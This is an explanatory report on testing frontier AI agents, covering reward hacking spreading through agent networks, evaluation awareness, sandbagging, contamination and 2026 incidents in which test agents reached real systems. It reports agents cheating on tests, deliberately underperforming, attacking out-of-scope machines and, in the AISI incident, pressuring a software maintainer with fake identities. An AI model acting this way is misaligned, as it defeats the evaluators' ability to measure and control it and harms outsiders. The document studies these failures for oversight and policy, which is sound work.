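Agents can also copy each other's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments run in November with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

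When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share down to 12%.

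Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each patient infects, to judge whether a disease will spread. The same idea could work for agents. If a cheater has six neighbours and leads each of them to cheat with probability a, the reproduction number at the start is

R = 6a

At a = 10%, R is 0.6 and cheating dies out. At a = 30%, R is 1.8, and one cheat leads to about ten new ones in the fourth round. Cheating starts to spread when a passes about 17%, so a model update that raised a from 15% to 20% could cause it to spread, even though the change would look minor in a test of single agents.

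Vaid kept the model the same and altered only the record, so the experiments are strong evidence that other agents' work can change a model's behaviour. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in companies, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, and one OpenAI model accounted for 16,129 of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Even in the networks, cheating did not carry over to the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

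### Why teams can act less safely than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), another study from November, gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the test patients.

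With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test set contained 28 sepsis patients, so the team's programs missed about 16 more on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A regulator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's score alone, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

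Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to another. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to repair it when they found that it endangered patients. Differences in testing the program, discovering harm and repairing it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though this explanation fitted the news task less well. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

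Because the goals of improving safety and saving money conflicted, a program could raise its safety score by treating more patients, whatever the cost. The study therefore measures how teams and single agents choose between safety and money, and a hospital might not want the single agent's choice either. The study tested only Claude models.

### Agents that compete for the same resources

The agents in those teams worked for one employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people. Across 77 scenarios, it compared separate agents for each user with one coordinator that served everybody. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software.

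Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result on the shared computing budget. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could send each other messages and 7% when they couldn't. Larger groups had more trouble. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

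Simple rules solved some of these problems. At the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of the separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In the group orders, many agents had paid before reading the other agents' messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of cases rerun without the block.

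The comparison gives the coordinator an important advantage by letting it see every user's request. Competing companies would rarely share that much information. A coordinator for a whole industry would also create the single point of failure that the ten payment firms should avoid. Governments may have to accept somewhat worse coordination to reduce the risk of all systems failing at once.

Agents can also hinder each other by making similar decisions. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning avoided the emptier road. In the mixed groups with the largest gap in journey time, agents averaged 80.2 minutes and people averaged 43.5.

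*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why testing agents separately misses risks that arise when they act together. Groups of nine agents chose between resources that could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups all the agents saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one. With OpenAI's Sol model, agents chose one popular option about equally often in both conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216). But because the conditions differed in which agents made the same choice together, no group with a shared number completed all eight jobs, while nine of the groups with different numbers did.

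### Slow dependence

Institutions can become dependent on AI even if it works well. Suppose an office's AI system is unavailable for ten days a year, and staff can do 90% of the work by hand on those days, so the office loses one day's work a year. Five years later, the system is unavailable for only five days a year, but experienced staff have left and the remaining staff can do only 40% of the work by hand. The office now loses three days' work a year, even though the AI has become more reliable.

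No benchmark of the model would show this loss. Evaluators could measure it with regular drills in which an organisation switches the AI off for a day and counts how much work its staff complete. Drills are less useful for detecting gradual changes in judgement, such as when officials stop questioning a model's advice. To detect those, an organisation could occasionally insert advice it knows is wrong and record how often staff notice, provided someone can stop a bad decision before it affects anybody.

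### Simulations, stress tests and data from real use

| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether a change in the agents or their connections causes harm | May not resemble real organisations |
| Stress test | How much work stops in a chosen crisis | Covers only crises that somebody has imagined |
| Usage data | How many organisations depend on a model, and for what | Companies hold the data, and some dependencies are hidden |
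| Incident reports | Harm that has already happened | Misses harm that nobody notices or reports |
| Economic indicators | Large effects on jobs, prices or output | Slow to change, with many other possible causes |

Simulations are the best way to find causes, because researchers can change one thing at a time. But they are expensive, because running 74 of the scenarios from *Worse Together* just once, with messaging teams of Opus 5 agents, takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Hammond and colleagues suggest using smaller models as stand-ins for the most advanced ones. This would cost less, but researchers would first have to check that the smaller models behave similarly, and the differences between models in all three team studies suggest they may not.

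Banking supervisors run stress tests that apply the same hypothetical recession to every bank and calculate whether each would have enough capital left. A similar test for AI could estimate what would happen if the largest model provider were unavailable for three days.

Suppose that 60 of a country's 100 hospitals use AI provider A, 20 use B and 20 use C, and that B and C can each take on ten more hospitals. Every hospital that uses A has a plan to switch, so each passes a test on its own. Only a joint test would reveal that if A fails, just 20 of its 60 hospitals can switch, which leaves 40 without a system. B and C may fail too if they accept more customers than they can handle.

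Officials need usage data to design such a test. A simple measure of concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, which is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen hospitals use the same provider. Here it is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. But if C's product secretly runs on A's model, A's real share is 80% and the figure rises to 0.68. Officials would have to trace each product back to its model, which customers often can't do. Hammond and colleagues also propose tracking how much AI systems communicate with each other without people involved, and which systems the others depend on most.

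Incident reports can show whether these predictions come true, but the number of reports is hard to interpret without usage data. If reports double while use triples, the rate of reported incidents has fallen by a third. Reports can also arrive late. Paliskara and colleagues cite news coverage of OpenAI agents that hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026. The public learned about the hijacking only in September. The EU's Code of Practice requires providers to report serious incidents, but a failure across several models may look minor to each provider. An authority would need to combine reports that identify the model, its version and the time of the failure to recognise it.

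Economic indicators are most useful as a check on the other methods. A rise in unemployment or a fall in share prices could have many causes, and by the time AI's effect is clear in the statistics, institutions may struggle to reverse it.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within days of each other. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

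Five serious outages in a week may seem too many for coincidence, but that depends on how common they normally are. If serious outages occur independently at an average rate of m per week, the chance of exactly k in a given week is

P(k) = e⁻ᵐmᵏ / k!

If serious outages average two a week, there is a 94% chance that at least one week in a year will have five or more. At one a week, the chance is 17%, and at one a fortnight it is about 1%. An investigator therefore needs a record of earlier outages and a definition of "serious" fixed in advance, because choosing the definition after the event so that it includes all five would be misleading.

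Even a cluster too large for coincidence could have causes other than AI, such as a shared supplier or a busy season for updates. AI could also be the cause in several ways. An attacker might have used AI to break in, or a company might have installed faulty code that AI wrote. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a more indirect route, in which AI tools find security flaws, companies rush to repair them before hackers strike, and these repairs cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such repairs, while Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

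Better records would make the indirect route measurable. Suppose 10,000 routine patches cause 20 outages, and 1,000 urgent patches for flaws that AI found cause five. At the routine rate, the urgent patches would have caused two outages, so the other three are probably due to the rush or to the difficulty of the repairs. A fair assessment would also have to estimate how many break-ins the urgent patches prevented, because without them AI's effect on security could have been much worse than three outages.

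### Is there a government standard?

None of the main American, European or international documents on testing frontier models appears to set a measurable limit for risks from many AI systems acting together. The American order covers the hacking ability of individual models. The Code of Practice lists interaction with other AI systems as a source of risk, but each provider assesses its own models and sets its own criteria. The international network's guidance on automated tests does not cover agents.

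The closest thing to a standard measure is probably the AI Act's presumption that a model has high reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The threshold helps identify widely used models, but it doesn't measure how many of those businesses would stop working if the model failed, or whether their other suppliers would fail too. Hacker and colleagues cite research that contrasts financial regulators' relatively explicit mandates and indicators with the vagueness of the EU's digital laws.

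*Regulating AI Agents* argues that rules for individual models and systems will probably miss risks that arise when agents operate in the real world, and that responsibility becomes fragmented when many companies contribute to one agent. A measurable standard could avoid part of this problem by limiting disruption to the services people need. For example, a government could require that a three-day failure of any single AI provider stop no more than 5% of emergency hospital admissions. The 5% limit would be a political choice, but a joint stress test could show whether the country meets it. Providers could not meet this standard alone because the result also depends on hospitals' backup plans, so health authorities and AI supervisors would have to set and enforce it together.

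## What makes test results unreliable or out of date?

Test results can mislead a regulator even if it builds and scores its 200 hacking tasks carefully. Within months, every leading model may solve nearly all the tasks. A model may have learned the answers in training, or may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. It may also leave the test environment and attack someone's real computer.

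### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. In the simple statistical model of ability and difficulty that NIST's statisticians use, one extra unit of ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. If each AI model is tested on 200 tasks, the margin of error for that 3-point difference is about 3.5 points, so a regulator couldn't tell which model was better.

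A benchmark can become out of date within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of game-like environments, in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. The benchmark can therefore still distinguish between models tested with the standard setup, but it can no longer measure progress in what the best models can do with a setup adapted to them.

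Government tests face the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that by about May 2026, two models had solved one of its multi-step cyber-attack simulations from start to finish. In July, the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one.

Official guidance can take longer to produce than AI models take to master a benchmark. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. That was 20 months after the network was founded, more than twice the time between the first and the perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is a little unfair, because advice on keeping records or calculating error margins stays useful for longer. But tasks and thresholds go out of date quickly, so governments would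 do well to keep them in a separate annex that officials can replace within weeks.

Vanschoren's proposal to update benchmarks every six months would help, but ARC-AGI-3 would have had only one review, in September, before a model reached 100%. Officials could respond faster if scores triggered the updates. For example, they could replace a test as soon as any model solves 80% of it, provided they have a harder one ready.

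Harder tests are expensive. To measure how difficult 100 40-hour tasks are, three skilled people might each attempt all of them, which would take 12,000 hours of work and cost €600,000 at €50 an hour. At the pace METR measured in November, models' time horizon would grow from 27 hours to 40 in about two months, possibly before those people had finished.

Officials also have to find the score on the new test that matches the old threshold. They can do this by running several models on both sets of tasks. If the old threshold was 75%, and models that score 75% on the old set score about 40% on the new one, 40% becomes the new threshold. This works only while some models score in the middle range on both tests, so officials should do it before the old test becomes useless.

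A result can go out of date even if the benchmark stays useful. AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured capability, so last year's score may understate what the same model can do with more of it. The institute also found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A decision to allow a model because its filters work well may therefore need review within half a year, when criminals may be able to download an equally capable model without the filters.

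### Contamination and training to the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on much of the public web, so a benchmark that anyone can download may well end up there, along with discussions of its solutions. If a model has memorised a share c of the tasks and can solve a share p of the others, then

score = c + (1 − c)p

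Suppose a regulator examines any model that scores above 75% on a set of hacking tasks. A model that can solve 70% of such tasks, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the set, would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% and be examined even though its ability is below the threshold. An inflated score is more dangerous in a test of safeguards, because a model that has learned to refuse the published harmful requests would look safe but might still comply with new ones.

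Developers can also train a model on thousands of questions similar to those in a benchmark, without using the benchmark itself. The model improves mostly at that kind of question, so its score rises more than its usefulness or danger outside the test.

Evaluators have several partial defences. They can keep test items private so that models can't learn them from the web. But if the developer hosts the model, testers have to send it their questions, so a private set becomes less secure each time they use it. Evaluators can instead write new items after the model's training data ends, for example about a recently discovered software flaw. But the difficulty of these items isn't yet known, and they don't stay new for long.

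A canary string is a long random code included in every file of a benchmark. AI developers can search their training data for the code and delete the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly included at least one of the files. The method depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails when someone copies a question to a forum or translates it without including the code.

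Measuring contamination directly requires the training data, which most developers keep private. Outsiders can instead compare a model's scores on old and fresh tasks of similar difficulty. If a contaminated model scores 76% on the old tasks and 70% on the fresh ones, the gap is six points. With 200 tasks in each set, the margin of error on that gap is about nine points, too large to rule out chance. With 1,000 in each, it is about four points, which is small enough to detect the gap.

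A large gap in scores can have more than one explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse in the EuroSafeAI index's workplace scenarios than on the original, published questions. It may have learned those questions, or it may behave worse under pressure.

### Answers that models find during the test

An agent with internet access can raise its score by finding answers online while it works. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes using an AI monitor to look for actions that broke a task's rules or went beyond its scope. Every model analysed tried to cheat in some of the hacking tests, although no prompt told it to. Common methods included searching online for solutions and attacking machines that were not part of the task.

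More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that cheating depends more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is. The institute treats its figures as minimums because the monitor misses some cases. Asking the models cannot replace monitoring, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when researchers asked about their behaviour.

AISI warns that cheating by models can, in the worst case, invalidate a test result entirely, and cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI mainly counters this by having people read the transcripts of every capability evaluation it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has affected the published results. If one transcript takes an hour to read, 1,000 take one person 25 working weeks. Better monitors would reduce this work, though more capable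 models may also find ways to cheat that are harder to notice.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The figure also appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

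Developers see the same trend. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic looks for signs of awareness in both its models' internal activity and their written output. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the signs of awareness seem connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, according to company documentation cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

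*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is AISI's study of its own security incident in July 2026, in which a model attacked real people during a hacking test. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and read the models' reasoning. Their results add to the published figures on awareness, which differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

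| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI's pre-release test) | Mythos 5.2: 96% |
| Transcripts in which internal signs of awareness seemed connected to a choice (Anthropic) | Mythos 5.2: 43%; Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |
| Simulated hacking runs in which the model stated that its tools' results were fabricated (Järviniemi and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra: 89%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 24%; each of the others: under 10% |
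| Simulated hacking runs in which the model considered, unprompted, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Mythos 5: 2% |
| Answers that identified a test of alignment when researchers asked about the purpose afterwards (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Mythos 5: 45% |
| Suspicion of a simulation during work inside OpenAI | 0.76% |

The two figures for Mythos 5 show that a model may recognise a test far more often than it says so, though the researchers' question may have made the model suspicious. The OpenAI figure shows that models sometimes suspect a simulation when they are doing real work. They can also suspect one for poor reasons. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether a person it had targeted was real, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation in 12% of its answers, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

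### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A model may suspect it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway. The percentages above mostly measure how often models suspect a test. Anthropic's measure comes closer to behaviour because it looks for a connection between the suspicion and a choice the model makes, but that choice could be trivial, and the suspicion could have made the model act better or worse. The main criticism in cheema's article is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect.

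Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, evaluators will observe misbehaviour in about 1.2% of them (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5%). If it suspects a test in only 0.76% of real uses, it will misbehave in almost 5% of them, about four times as often. But if suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, the test result is accurate even though the model was suspicious in almost every run.

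Evaluators can't tell whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour just by comparing runs with and without suspicion, because a strange task may cause both suspicion and misbehaviour. The comparison would also have too little data, since only 40 of 1,000 runs would be free of suspicion, with about two cases of misbehaviour among them.

A randomised experiment would be more informative. Evaluators could take 1,000 realistic tasks and add a clue that suggests a test, such as an obviously invented company name, to a random half. If the model misbehaved in 5 of the 500 runs with the clue and 25 of the 500 without it, the difference would be too large to be explained by chance. Evaluators would also need to check that the clue changed how often the model suspected a test. If it suspected a test in both versions, equal rates of misbehaviour would not show whether suspicion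 affects its behaviour.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could also weaken the signals associated with being in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. They would need to compare the effect with that of other changes of the same size, because any interference can affect behaviour. Another check is to compare test results with records of real use, where developers have them.

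Järviniemi and colleagues did a related experiment on the July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a real software project while describing the people involved as simulated. To test whether this mistake explained the attack, they recreated the situation offline. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

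After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. This is good evidence that the model's stated belief in a simulation was not the main cause of its behaviour. The researchers suspect that training biased Mythos 5's reasoning by rewarding it for finishing tasks, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

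In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none of its 300 runs. Anthropic's newer models seem much safer, but they were also much more likely to recognise when their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the models improved or only became better at noticing the test.

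A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. The model may behave worse than it would in reality if it thinks its targets are simulated, because it expects no one to get hurt, or better if it thinks someone is checking its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model called the situation a simulation, since the models in the real incidents also called their situations simulations. It makes sense to give less weight to good behaviour from a suspicious model until an experiment shows that suspicion doesn't change how it behaves.

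To keep models from recognizing tests, evaluators usually make the tests more realistic. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of the work that models do inside AI companies. But small details can still reveal a test. In another experiment, an agent in an AISI sandbox identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures.

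Evaluators can also observe unfinished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites evaluation awareness as one reason that testing only the final version is not enough, and notes that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Observing ordinary work inside a company is less artificial than a test, but it covers only the situations that happen to arise.

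### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and a regulator might then mistake it for a weak model and exempt it from further scrutiny. The British institute earlier found no spontaneous sandbagging, but that result is less reassuring because models recognised tests at high rates in 2026.

Crude sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, leaves signs that evaluators can check for. A model that guesses on 200 four-option questions should score about 25%. If it scores 10%, it can almost certainly identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. Evaluators can also look for unexplained failures, such as a model solving difficult tasks but not easy ones of the same kind. Or they can train the model briefly on correct answers. If its score then rises by more than such brief training could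 explain, the model probably already had the ability.

Researchers can test such checks with an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that hide their abilities and another tries to identify those models. AISI used one to evaluate ten detection methods in December 2025. These games are useful because the first team knows which models are hiding their abilities. However, a model trained to sandbag for an experiment may behave differently from one that started sandbagging without being trained to, so a method that works in the game may still miss a real case.

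### When tests reach the outside world

In 2026, models from several companies reached real systems during tests. The table shows how this happened in three of the cases.

| Case | How the model reached outside systems | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | An agent broke out of its test environment | Build stronger isolation |
| Four incidents at Anthropic | A configuration error connected the tests to the internet | Check the connection before every run |
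| AISI in July | The testers deliberately allowed internet access | Grant only the access that the task needs |

Anthropic says the same outside partner built all the tests in its cases. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which turned out to be false. To look for similar cases, the company scanned its records and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, but it found none as severe. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents with models from Meta and Google.

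The British incident is the best documented by a government. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

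The agents were trying to complete their task, but the design of the test contributed to what they did. The institute had switched off the developers' filters, which is normal in a test of maximum capability. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. The actions began on 25 July, but the institute had no dedicated live monitoring of the test and discovered them on 28 July through its general security monitoring. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

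The incident also affected the quality of the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 9% to 33%. But the agents had internet access, and one left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, which later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

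AISI concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves (AISI, 2026). This is sensible because evaluators run so many tests that, without isolation, even rare failures of the model's training could cause harm. If one run in 1,000 leads to an attack on an outsider, the chance of at least one attack in 5,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

For most tests, evaluators can provide local copies of the software and reference pages that an agent needs. If a test requires the internet, they can allow only certain sites, prevent the agent from creating accounts or posting messages, and have a monitor stop the run if the agent goes beyond the task. However, a restricted test may understate how much a model could help a real attacker, who has access to the whole internet. Missing websites may also make the environment look artificial, which makes the model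 more likely to detect that it is being tested.

Greater security takes governments time as well as money. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most evaluation activity around 1 October, about nine weeks later. Several of its teams had worked on the changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. At the pace METR measured, the time horizon of the best models would have grown by about half during the pause. Nine weeks is also more than twice the 30 days of early access that the American framework allows, so a government that starts building a secure environment only when a new model arrives will probably finish after the model's release.

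## Who should run the tests, and how much should be published?

Britain's AI Security Institute published a detailed report on its own testing accident, including the number of runs in which agents attacked outsiders. The American government has published neither the hacking benchmark that Executive Order 14409 required nor the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The public can therefore judge how well the British institute works, but not how well the American programme does. There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret, but they don't justify hiding all of it.

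### Reasons for secrecy

Models can learn the answers to a published test. Developers can also use published items to generate similar ones for training, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the innovation ministry, ISED. Withholding a few items therefore does little to prevent this, so evaluators have to withhold a large proportion.

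Some test items are also dangerous to publish. A test of biological or hacking skill may contain detailed answers about making weapons or breaking into networks, and a record of successful jailbreaks gives attackers instructions to follow. Even a list of topics can show hostile states where officials think the country is weak, for example if a third of a government's hacking tasks concern one brand of power-station controller.

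Companies will probably also give deeper access to a tester that keeps what it learns confidential, because handing over an unreleased model risks leaking their methods to competitors. This applies mainly to voluntary testing. If the law required companies to provide access, the government would have less need to offer secrecy in exchange.

### Reasons for openness

Outsiders find mistakes that testers miss, as the Princeton researchers did when they found wrong answers in τ-bench. If a marking program rejects some correct exploits, a dangerous model could score below the threshold. Outside researchers might notice the fault after reading a few transcripts, but in a secret test it could go unnoticed for years.

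Openness also lets other laboratories repeat a test. If a second team gets a similar result with its own questions, the first result probably didn't come from a quirk of the original questions or the software.

The public also needs to judge the tester. ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can look for bias and ask for further tests. Governments have interests too, and may want their own country's companies to succeed. An intelligence agency may prefer to use a security flaw that a model has found rather than report it. Publishing on a regular schedule helps because people notice when a report is missing.

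### What to publish and what to withhold

The Canadian institute says evaluators should disclose as much as possible by default, but withhold hazardous data, attack methods and enough test items to prevent contamination. They should give the public enough detail to understand the result, give trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes more sensitive material under controls, and tell the developer which specific weaknesses it has to repair.

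This advice deals mostly with methods, items and results. The same reasoning extends to thresholds and decisions.

| Part of the test | Reason to publish | Reason to withhold | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Others can find faults and repeat the work | Attack techniques could help criminals | Publish all but the attack techniques |
| Items | Others can find wrong answers | Models can learn them, and some are hazardous | Publish a few examples and let vetted outsiders check the rest |
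| Thresholds | Everyone knows the rule | Developers may aim just below it | Publish |
| Scores | Officials and buyers can compare models | Criminals may learn which model suits them best | Publish with error margins, after a delay if necessary |
| Decisions | The public can hold officials to account | They may reveal a company's plans | Publish with reasons once the model is out |

ISED leaves open how many items to withhold. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model solves about 75% of them. If the tester publishes 500, the score on the private half has a margin of error of 3.8 points. If it publishes only 100, the margin on the other 900 is 2.8 points. Publishing fewer items makes it harder to detect contamination, because the margin of error on the gap between public and private scores grows from about five points to nine. But a regulator that bases its decision on the private score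 doesn't need to know exactly how much a model has learned from the public items.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that a tester can publish scores that let readers compare models without revealing its test items. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps the items private but publishes its methods and results, with 78 model reports so far. In November 2026 it reported that jailbreak attacks seeking help with chemical weapons broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7% of single attempts, and those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4%.

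Anyone who can't see the hidden items still has to trust that they are sound. A government could reduce this problem by letting a vetted outsider read 60 randomly chosen items. If the reviewer found no faults, the rule of three would put the share of faulty items below about 5%, and the government could publish that finding without revealing any questions.

Secrecy protects thresholds less well than it protects test items. Under the American order, developers can ask whether a model qualifies as covered. In principle, seven yes-or-no answers could locate a threshold on a 100-point scale to within a point, because each answer can halve the remaining range. A real company would learn less, since it would have to estimate its models' scores with its own tests. But over several releases the leading developers will probably get a fair idea of the threshold, while the public learns nothing. The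 EU publishes its computing threshold and must publish a list of the models it classifies as having systemic risk, so a government can regulate frontier models without keeping either secret.

### The hidden American framework

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August without disclosing the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The group wanted the framework, the names of the "trusted partners" who get models early, and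 the legal basis for the arrangement.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", for which the office cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the office refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

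Some of those pages may describe real weaknesses in American networks. It is harder to see why officials could not release even part of a framework they had decided to share with the participating companies. Publishing a legal basis or a list of selection criteria would not help anyone break into those networks either.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the programme's structure as well as its secrecy. The NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the final decision on each model, and no outside experts can catch mistakes. The federation, a science-policy group, also objects that there are no public criteria for trusted partners, and it wants NIST to publish some based on the functions a partner performs. Publishing them would have little downside and would show whether a small hospital group has any chance of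 getting early access.

### CAISSI's independence and budget

CAISI, the civilian testing centre, has also become less open. In June it was told to stop publishing reports on leading models, which intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful AI, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that in August Congress began asking about the halt.

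The halt is not complete, as the draft guidance on uplift studies and the assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 show, but neither is a substitute for results on American models. Publishing results for a Chinese model but not for American ones is awkward for a centre that also has to defend American companies against foreign regulation.

The Associated Press describes the centre as small and unsettled. A new director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing or secure laboratories. The NSA has its own money for classified work, so the centre's budget understates what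 the United States can spend on tests. But the order's benchmark covers only hacking, and the centre also has to deal with biological and chemical risks.

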